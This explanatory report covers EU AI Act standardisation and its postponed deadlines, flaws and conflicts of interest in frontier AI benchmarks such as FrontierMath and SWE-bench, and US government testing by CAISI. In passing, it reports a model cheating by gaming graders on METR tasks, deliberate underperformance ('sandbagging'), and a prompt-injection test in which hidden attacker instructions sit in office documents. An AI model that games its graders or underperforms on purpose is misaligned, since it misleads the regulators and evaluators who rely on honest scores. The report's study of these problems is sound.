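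EN 18286, the first of the standards to reach public enquiry, covers the quality management system that the job-screening company in the example would need. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's recognition took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The consumer body ANEC helped draft the standard and pushed for stronger consumer protection, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

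CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", but also describes it as one of the first building blocks. EN 18286 covers how a company organises and documents its work. A company could follow it perfectly and still sell a system that makes too many mistakes, which is why the Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight. Companies can buy the document from standards shops such as iTeh Standards. Because the Commission has recognised the standard, anyone should also be able to request a copy from the Commission, based on the reasoning of the 2024 court ruling.

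### The Omnibus law and the new dates

In its Digital Omnibus package of 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. The proposal tied their start to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes. Once the Commission confirmed that enough support existed, companies would have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring and policing, and twelve months for AI built into regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

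The European Parliament and the member states kept the proposal's two final deadlines but dropped the link to standards. Under the final law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the duties start 16 months later than the AI Act originally required for uses such as hiring and 12 months later for AI in products. The job-screening company therefore has until 2 December 2027 to comply. Under the proposal, it would have had to comply by 1 September 2027 if the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 March.

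Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also avoid giving companies an incentive to delay the standards, because a company on JTC 21 that disliked the duties could have postponed them, up to the final deadline, by prolonging a technical argument. There is no sign that any company did this, but outsiders would have struggled to detect it because the experts' affiliations are unpublished. However, companies now get the full postponement even if every standard is ready early.

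The late standards were a real reason for the delay. JTC 21 had missed its first deadline seven months before the Commission's proposal, and its first standard gained legal effect about ten weeks after the duties were originally due to start. In April 2025, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) had already described the difficulties the standards posed for AI providers, particularly start-ups, although two of the three worked for a company that tests AI. The law lists "the delayed availability of standards" as a reason, along with missing guidance and the late creation of national enforcement authorities. Member states were responsible for setting up those authorities, so faster work by JTC 21 wouldn't have removed every official reason for the delay.

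Political pressure also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered duties on general-purpose models, which don't depend on JTC 21's standards. The Omnibus makes permanent changes that delays to the standards don't explain. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, it moves machinery out of the Act's main system into separate rules, after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. It also reduces the information some companies must register and simplifies paperwork for smaller firms.

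The late standards probably explain why some postponement was so easy to justify, while the pressure to cut costs better explains the permanent changes. Neither explains why the delay had to last 16 months. Because the Act itself imposes the duties, not the standards, lawmakers could have kept the original date, issued interim guidance and told authorities to be lenient at first. Careful companies would have faced uncertainty and careless ones would have had an excuse, but people affected by high-risk systems would have had some protection sooner.

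If the remaining standards are ready by the end of 2026 and the Commission takes three months to recognise each one, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about eight months before the first new deadline. The Omnibus has added to the standards bodies' work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that would let manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and other product laws together.

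### Specifications written by the Commission

If harmonised standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that don't meet the terms of the request or adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only if it has recognised no standard covering the same requirements and expects to recognise none within a reasonable time. It must then consult an advisory forum and get the specifications through a committee of member states. If it later recognises a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

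After April 2025 the Commission could argue that JTC 21 had missed the deadline, but it was harder to argue that no standards would arrive within a reasonable time, because the committee was still promising them in 2026. By extending the deadline to August 2026, the Commission also weakened its own case for adopting common specifications. It had another reason not to rush. Under the Act's preamble, common specifications are an exceptional fallback, and the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay.

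Common specifications would solve several problems with private standards. The EU would publish them in full for free, and elected governments would have a say in the text. The Commission could also amend a faulty one without waiting for a private committee. In 2022 it already issued common specifications for certain high-risk medical tests, including HIV tests, with detailed performance requirements for each.

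The strongest practical objection to the Commission writing its own text is that it may lack the expertise. It told the Ombudsman that it had enough in-house knowledge to review the AI standards, but finding faults in a draft is easier than writing one. A dozen officials couldn't readily replace a committee of specialists from across Europe. The 2022 medical specifications had the advantage of building on earlier EU work. Companies might have to follow a Commission text for a year and then switch to a different standard, and for those selling abroad, the text might not match international practice. Standards bodies may also lose interest in finishing a difficult draft if they expect the Commission to replace it.

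These objections are weaker for a single missing subject than for the whole set. If JTC 21 finished every subject except accuracy, the Commission could start from its unfinished draft, provided it could settle the copyright question. It could also limit the specification to the points companies most need, such as which errors to measure and report. It would have to begin well before December 2027, because consultation and the member states' vote take time and companies need several months to change their systems. The Omnibus left Article 41 unchanged, so the Commission still has to judge how late a standard must be before it steps in.

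## Privately made benchmarks for frontier AI

Private organisations make most of the well-known tests of frontier AI models, and some take money from the companies whose models they test. One such test maker in cybersecurity is Irregular, a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Anthropic has been building a security benchmark with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the US government is preparing a classified one.

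Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks are meant to help show whether high-risk systems are accurate and which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's own research centre, reviewed about 110 studies of the flaws in AI benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models.

### Who owns FrontierMath

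FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard maths problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems so that a computer could check the answers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research problems that can take experts weeks to solve.

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement published around January 2025 after complaints from contributors and researchers. OpenAI could see all 300 problems and the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

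Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get permission until just before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2 per cent. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI could have told them under its contract that the sponsor was an AI company, and it admitted that it should have been more open with them.

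In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and a reader advised getting that in writing. Branford and Kraft (2026) say in *The Benchmark Trap* that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

Epoch AI can check for leaks by comparing a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has never seen. A model that had learned the solutions should do better on the first group. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems (25 per cent) and 11 of the 20 held-out problems (55 per cent). A leak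 would produce the opposite gap, and Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

This is decent evidence that OpenAI's access didn't inflate that model's score by much, unless the held-out problems were far easier than the others. It doesn't show whether o3's original 25 per cent was sound, because Epoch AI hadn't finished the held-out set when OpenAI announced that score. OpenAI has denied training on the problems.

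Under the ownership terms, a regulator that wanted to read the questions before relying on them would still need the consent of OpenAI, one of the companies it would be regulating.

### Errors in 42 per cent of the problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. After people checked the problems, the final count was 147 of the original 350, or 42 per cent. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that this version fixed 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and dropped 5 from Tiers 1 to 3 and 7 from Tier 4.

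Some of these errors lasted about 15 months in the lower tiers and 11 months in Tier 4, judging by the file names in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which date the earlier sets to February and July 2025. Few outsiders could have noticed them, because only 12 problems were public.

The correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore mattered little to someone who only wanted to know which model was better at maths, but they would matter more if a law used a fixed score as a threshold. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. If each error made the official answer wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62 per cent. A rule for models scoring 70 per cent or more would then have applied to none on 11 June, but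 might have applied to several on 12 June, after the correction, although the models themselves had not changed.

Anyone who copies scores from Epoch AI also has to watch for such corrections. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republishes results for Tiers 1 to 3, and an archived copy dates from the day before the new version. A regulator that used a score in a decision would need to record which version of the test produced it.

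### Fourteen months from launch to saturation

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13 per cent that October, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent the following March. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 and says the model "saturates" the test. The correction explains some of the rise, because the old key had marked some right answers wrong, but it can't explain most of it.

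Earlier tests also quickly became too easy for AI models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites research showing that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its introduction. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI security testing, told Axios that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial reason to dismiss other people's tests, but his claim fits the other evidence.

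At this speed, a regulator would need a replacement under development when it adopted the first test.

Replacements for older benchmarks are getting harder to make. In a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argues that the next reasoning tests must give up at least one of four conveniences of the older ones: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade, and having human experts who can still beat the models. A test without these conveniences needs simulated computers, days of running time or expert graders, so a regulator has more to check before trusting the score.

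### The coding tests and OpenAI's audits

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. It gives the model a project's code and a description of a problem, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. University researchers built it, and in 2024 OpenAI worked with them to create SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had judged clear and fair. Developers soon routinely included SWE-bench Verified scores in announcements of new models.

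On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It examined 138 tasks (27.6 per cent of the set) that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these (82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks.

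The two faults can reinforce each other. Suppose the original programmer named a new function "clean_input", and the test checks for that name although the task never mentions it. A model that solves the problem properly but picks another name fails, while one that has memorised the original fix passes. The benchmark then rewards memory over skill, even among models with equal access to the training data.

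OpenAI was auditing a test that it had helped to create and that measured its own products. It had the necessary skills, since few other organisations could examine what a frontier model remembers from training. But it also had something to gain, and may not have minded retiring a prominent coding test, because Epoch AI's comparisons show that Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better at software engineering than their general ability would predict. OpenAI's findings have held up so far. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, although it is not fully independent because it receives funding from OpenAI for FrontierMath.

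OpenAI's choice of tasks matters more than its motive. It looked at tasks that models often failed, where it could find tests that were too strict and made models look worse than they are. Tests that are too lenient accept fixes that don't work, so they would mostly be among the tasks that models passed. A regulator would want an auditor to draw a random sample from both groups, because either kind of error can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

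OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and in 2026 it audited that benchmark too. SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, the company that has a joint research agreement with the US government's testing centre. Scale AI tried to prevent contamination by taking some tasks from start-ups' private code and keeping another group of tasks hidden. This should work better than using popular public projects, whose code and fixes are widely available online, but it doesn't prevent faulty tests and it leaves fewer people able to find them. For both benchmarks, the public has ended up relying on a company whose own models are tested to check the quality of the tests, mainly because nobody else has had that job.

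### How METR's scoring changes the answer

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on tasks of different lengths, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, k measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

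OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, meaning it got credit without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might find the program that grades its work and produce output that passes without solving the task. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

An invented example shows how the range can be so wide. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 64 hours. It cheats in 12, and in the other 8 it succeeds 4 times and fails 4 times. For simplicity, k = 1 and the curve is fitted to this one point.

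| How the 12 cheating attempts count | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 4 of 20, or 20% | 16 hours |
| Not at all | 4 of 8, or 50% | 64 hours |
| As successes | 16 of 20, or 80% | 256 hours |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR's calculation is more robust than this one because it fits a curve to many tasks, but METR's lowest figure must also come from counting cheating as failure, and its highest from counting it as success.

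If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, Sol would be exempt at 11.3 hours and covered at 71 or 270. If the law's wording were only "as measured by METR", METR's staff would decide, perhaps unintentionally, whether the law applied to OpenAI.

There is a reasonable case for counting cheating as failure, since a model that tampers with the grader hasn't shown that it can do the work. But under this law, the more a model cheated, the fewer safeguards it would need, because cheating would lower its time horizon. Counting cheating as success avoids that problem but credits the model with skills it may not have. The best course is probably to remove the opportunity to cheat and run the tasks again. If there isn't time, the law could apply whenever any reasonable scoring method puts the model above the law's threshold, and the developer would be free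 to produce better evidence.

The two higher figures are rough, whichever treatment is right. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 40-hour threshold would therefore be above the range METR considers reliable.

Legal thresholds also change what developers want from a test. Developers want high scores for advertising, so the usual worry is that scores are inflated. But when a high score brings new duties, a developer may prefer a low one. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train models to underperform on selected tests, which is called "sandbagging". Precautions against contamination do not catch sandbagging, because a model can underperform on questions it has never seen.

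### The harness and the margin of error

The software around a model, called the harness, can affect its result as much as the scoring method. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether models can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions. The best score at its launch in March 2026 was about 0.5 per cent. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* argues that the harness mattered as much as the model.

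The second harness used OpenAI's features for handling long sessions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI says its programming tool used to stay within this limit by repeatedly summarizing earlier work, which could lose details such as why a repair had failed. With Astra, the tool can keep notes and search the earlier material. Remembering which moves did nothing helps in a game whose rules the player has to discover.

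OpenAI advertised the 99.9 score, which is defensible as a measure of what a customer could achieve with its complete product but is a poor basis for comparison with models that used the standard harness. A commenter in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* noticed that OpenAI's comparison gave the older GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, beside a note estimating that Sol would score about 30 with the newer harness. If that estimate is right, a good part of the apparent jump between the two models came from software that could have helped both.

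A regulator has to choose a harness that suits the purpose of the rule. If the rule limits dangerous abilities, the stronger harness gives the better measure, since a determined user will build one. If it ranks products for government purchase, the regulator should either test every model with the same harness or let each developer use its best one.

Scores on small tests have more random error. On a test of 43 problems, the size of FrontierMath's corrected Tier 4, a score of 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of about 15 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) = 0.149), so the model might solve anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent of similar problems. If the pass mark is 50 per cent, a model that would solve 45 per cent of such problems on average has about a one-in-four chance of passing. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems, which is expensive when each one needs a research mathematician.

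Running the same problems again does not remove that error, but it reveals another, because a model may solve different problems each time. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, and it solved eight at least once. Epoch AI could truthfully have reported 13 per cent for one run or 17 per cent for the two combined, so a rule should specify how many attempts a model gets.

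### Open questions or hidden ones

Anyone can check a public test for mistakes, bias and irrelevant questions, but published questions tend to end up in training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized the old ones.

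Hidden questions prevent this only if they stay hidden, and testing a model tends to expose them. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could record it. For this reason, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions from an earlier ARC test and withheld its most secret questions.

Hiding the questions also lets errors persist, as they did in FrontierMath, and the public has to trust that the test measures what its name suggests. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which more than half either used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave none. Slightly under half came with no evidence or argument that they measured what they were meant to. If such a benchmark is also secret, outsiders can't read the questions to judge for themselves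 what it measures.

Secrecy may not even bring scores closer to what users experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six imaginary AI companies competing for 51 groups of customers while 13 benchmarks rate their models. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most of them, but widened it on a few. The simulation can't show how often this happens in reality and is meant only as a source of hypotheses. Still, the logic is sound, because hiding the questions stops companies from memorising them but doesn't change what the test rewards. If it gives too much weight to coding and too little to safety, a company trying to score well can still improve the wrong things.

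### Publishing the design and hiding the content

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark's "design" and hiding its "content". The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the method of combining the results into a score.

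Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later marks. Since at least 2006, NIST has similarly tested every vendor's face recognition software on the same hidden photographs and published detailed results. Scale AI also hides the data behind its private leaderboards, but publishes only broad descriptions of what they cover.

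Part of the argument comes from economics. A worker who knows exactly which tasks earn a bonus may neglect the others. Uncertainty about which tasks will count encourages more even effort, at least under some assumptions about what the worker knows and how much risk they will accept. Similarly, a developer facing unseen questions has more reason to improve a model generally than to practise for the test.

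This division seems sensible for voluntary research, but the scoring should be public when it determines whether a legal threshold is met. The result in the METR case depended entirely on a scoring rule. If METR had kept that rule secret along with its tasks, OpenAI could not have known whether a law with a 40-hour threshold applied, and the public could not have known how close the decision was. Publishing the treatment of cheating, the number of attempts and the harness would reveal very little about the tasks. Publishing the scoring weights is harder to justify, because a developer who knows that coding counts for half the total will work on coding. A regulator can probably accept that, since the firms it regulates need to know what counts toward their scores.

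Publishing the design would not have exposed FrontierMath's errors either. Somebody has to read the hidden questions, and that reader should not be their author or a company whose models they test. Florida's confidential inspections of hurricane models are a workable precedent. Inspectors could check just a sample. If 42 per cent of a test's problems are faulty, a random sample of ten has a 99.6 per cent chance of including at least one faulty problem (1 − 0.58^10). For FrontierMath, checking ten problems might still take several specialists weeks, but that is far less work than reviewing 350. The specialists would also have to recognise the errors.

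A test maker can also publish old questions once it has replaced them. Outsiders can then judge the quality of a whole past test without spoiling the current one. The drawback is that the maker has to keep writing new questions of the same difficulty. If it misjudges the difficulty, a score of 60 per cent this year won't mean the same as 60 per cent last year.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

The developer also has information it wants to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict using sets. P_D and P_E are the private information of the developer and the evaluator, and R_D and R_E are what each needs from the other. A "mutual privacy problem" arises when P_D overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_D, so that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

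The developer wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are very expensive to create and easy to copy), its training data and details of its safeguards. But an evaluator needs some way to search the training data to tell whether the model has seen the test questions. It may also want a version without safeguards, to find out what the model can do if somebody removes them. The evaluator also wants to hide its questions, and sometimes its methods. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements protect developers' secrets much better than evaluators'.

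A developer could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Meta's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version a unique, arbitrary identifier, which reveals nothing about how the model works. An evaluator or regulator could then confirm that the tested version is the one on sale, provided the developer can't attach the same identifier to another version.

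For the rest they look to cryptography and special hardware. A typical hardware scheme would work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a testing program, and both inspect it.
2. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
3. A sealed area of a processor proves with a digital signature that it is running the agreed program. Only then do both sides release their keys to it.
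4. The program tests the model inside the sealed area. It gives out the score and a digital fingerprint of the model, then deletes everything else.

The evaluator tests the model without getting its weights or showing the developer the questions. The fingerprint also prevents anyone from switching versions later. If the hardware works as intended, this arrangement would remove the main way that running a hidden test spoils it.

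However, this approach would have reported Sol's cheating as success, because it gives out only a score and evaluators usually catch cheating by reading what the model did. The evaluator would need the full record of each attempt, which developers may be reluctant to share because competitors could learn from it. Large models also run on many processors at once, and all the processors and the links between them would have to be secure. Some tests require a model to use the internet or other outside software, which is difficult in a sealed environment. The approach works much better for a fixed list of questions with short answers than for the long practical tasks that are replacing them.

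A narrower use of cryptography may be more practical. Existing methods let two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. An evaluator could use one to count how many test questions appear word for word in a developer's training data. This could establish contamination, but a count of zero would not rule it out, because the method would miss questions that had been rewritten or translated.

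### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's latest mathematics test avoids much of the conflict between openness and secrecy. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős from 652 on a public website. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI tested five AI systems, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 3 per cent (two problems).

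The questions are public because no answers exist to leak. People also don't need to trust Epoch AI's marking, since a proof that Lean accepts is valid no matter who submits it. But an expert still has to translate each conjecture into Lean accurately, or a model can prove the wrong statement.

Later models may train on a published solution, so each success uses up one of the test's questions. With a top score of two out of 68, the test currently hardly distinguishes between models. Few other subjects have a program like Lean that can check answers, and the abilities that regulators worry about most are among the hardest to measure in the open. No program can certify that a plan for a cyberattack would work against a real company, and testing a new method of making a nerve agent by following it would be a crime.

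### Who should pay, and for which tests

Esposito and Zhang argue for public funding on the grounds that private makers will spend too little on quality. In their model, a maker pays the whole cost of improving a benchmark but receives only a fraction, α, of the value, because regulators, customers and journalists can use the scores for free. Suppose that spending $I million makes a test worth $2√I million to society. The best spending level for society is then $1 million. The maker's own best level is $α² million, which is $62,500 if it receives a quarter of the value.

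The size of the gap depends on α, which nobody has measured here, but its direction is convincing. The gap also helps explain why AI companies pay for tests. A developer can use a benchmark in its own research and marketing, so it has more reason to pay for one than an independent maker does. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before OpenAI funded FrontierMath.

The same paper argues that the cost of replacing questions rises steeply as models improve, because few people can write questions hard enough to separate the best models. Its evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies them and so has an interest in the conclusion. Epoch AI reportedly paid mathematicians between $300 and $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem, or at most $300,000 for 300 problems. A government could easily afford that, so question writers' fees are not the main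 obstacle. It might find it harder to recruit the writers and reviewers, and to do so again 14 months later.

NIST's face recognition tests show that a government can run a respected hidden test for years. But NIST also fell far behind on its database of software vulnerabilities, so public funding has to continue after a test launches. A government that promotes its national AI industry, or buys from it, may also prefer not to publish bad news about it. Esposito and Zhang propose putting public tests under independent governance, with secret questions and open procedures.

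Branford and Kraft worry about bias in benchmarks, which public money alone would not fix. They cite research on 20 question-and-answer benchmarks which found that elite Western institutions had made most of the popular ones, and that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. A high score on such a test may be little help to a health ministry in Kenya that needs to know how a model handles local drug names, mixed Swahili and English, or a clinic without a laboratory. One large national benchmark, publicly funded or not, could make this worse if everybody treated its score as a general measure of quality. People who know the local language and conditions are better placed to write questions about them.

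The objection to many local tests is that each would be small, and nobody could compare the results. If ten cities split a budget for 400 questions, the margin of error at a score of 50 per cent would rise from 5 percentage points to about 15. Local bodies would also struggle to keep their questions secret and to find out why a model had failed.

These costs matter most for thresholds that should be the same everywhere. A model's ability to help someone make a chemical weapon does not depend much on the city, and a mistake in testing for it could affect every country, so the case for a large, expensive and carefully guarded public test is strong. A school or hospital choosing a product needs less precision. If a chatbot gives wrong answers to 20 of 43 questions about a city's housing benefits, the city can safely decide not to use it, whatever the margin of error. National funding could support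 local testing too, by paying for shared testing software and statistical advice while local people write the questions.

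## Federal testing of frontier AI in the United States

The US government's main tester of frontier AI models is a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It uses its own tests, tests made by others, and one it developed with a private company. In June 2026 the president ordered a group of security and finance agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking capabilities.

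### Access by agreement

CAISI can't demand access to a model or block its release. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It made the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

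Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department also took down the part of its website that described the May 2026 agreements, without giving a reason. An AI developer that refuses testing by CAISI gives up much less than a hurricane model vendor in Florida, which can't sell its model for use in rate filings if it refuses to let the state's experts inspect it.

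The public has seen the results of only a few evaluations. At least five that CAISI published between September 2025 and July 2026 were of Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison. When the first came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a NIST statement that it was "clear that American AI dominates". His department promotes American industry, so it has an interest in that result. But CAISI publishes its scores for each test, and outsiders can check the scores on public tests by rerunning them.

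### Who made CAISI's tests

CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026. The model is "open-weight", which means anyone can download and run it on their own computers. The table shows who made each of the nine capability tests and the scores, in per cent, that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Subject | Maker | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
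|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Hacking | Carnegie Mellon researchers | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking | CAISI, from Arizona State University puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Programming | CAISI | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | OpenAI | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science | OpenAI | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | New York University researchers | 91.4 | 95.5 |
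| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | CAISI, from a practice contest | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | CAISI, from a student contest | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | CAISI, from a student contest | 97.8 | 98.7 |

CAISI took four of the nine tests from others and assembled four more from problems others had written. The ninth, PortBench, is the only one CAISI developed entirely itself and the only one that isn't public. It tests a model's ability to rewrite a program in another programming language.

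OpenAI made two of the tests, FrontierScience on its own and SWE-bench Verified with university researchers. CAISI used both to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals'. Making the tests doesn't seem to have helped OpenAI, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by half a point on FrontierScience.

The age of the borrowed tests is a bigger problem. CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified five months after OpenAI's audit had found faulty tasks in it and signs that models had trained on other tasks. GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on that test but 36 points behind on PortBench, which nobody could have trained on from public sources. This pattern is what contamination would produce but doesn't prove it happened, because PortBench is also harder and tests a different skill, which leaves more room for a gap. The three maths tests are close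 to useless for comparing top models, since all five models in CAISI's table scored at least 95 per cent on each.

CAISI has also written private tests of security and safeguards. In HijackEval, a model works through a simulated office's email, calendar and documents, where the testers have hidden an attacker's instructions, and CAISI counts how often the model follows them. Another test consists of 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of these, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working attacks but state no malicious purpose. If a rule required models to refuse hacking requests, GLM-5.2 could therefore pass or fail depending on which test the rule named.

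CAISI uses Inspect, a test harness from the UK AI Security Institute, and adapted ExploitBench to run on it. Details of the set-up changed the scores here too. CAISI ran the maths tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

Tests are also easier to keep secret from some developers than from others. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on servers it controlled, so Z.ai and DeepSeek never saw the PortBench tasks. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the tasks left its computers. The American developers, whose models CAISI most needs to test before release, therefore have a better chance of seeing the hidden tasks.

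### Two months behind, or eight

CAISI combines its test results into a single figure for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. A model gets more credit for solving questions that most others fail, and CAISI can compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

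CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored it at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

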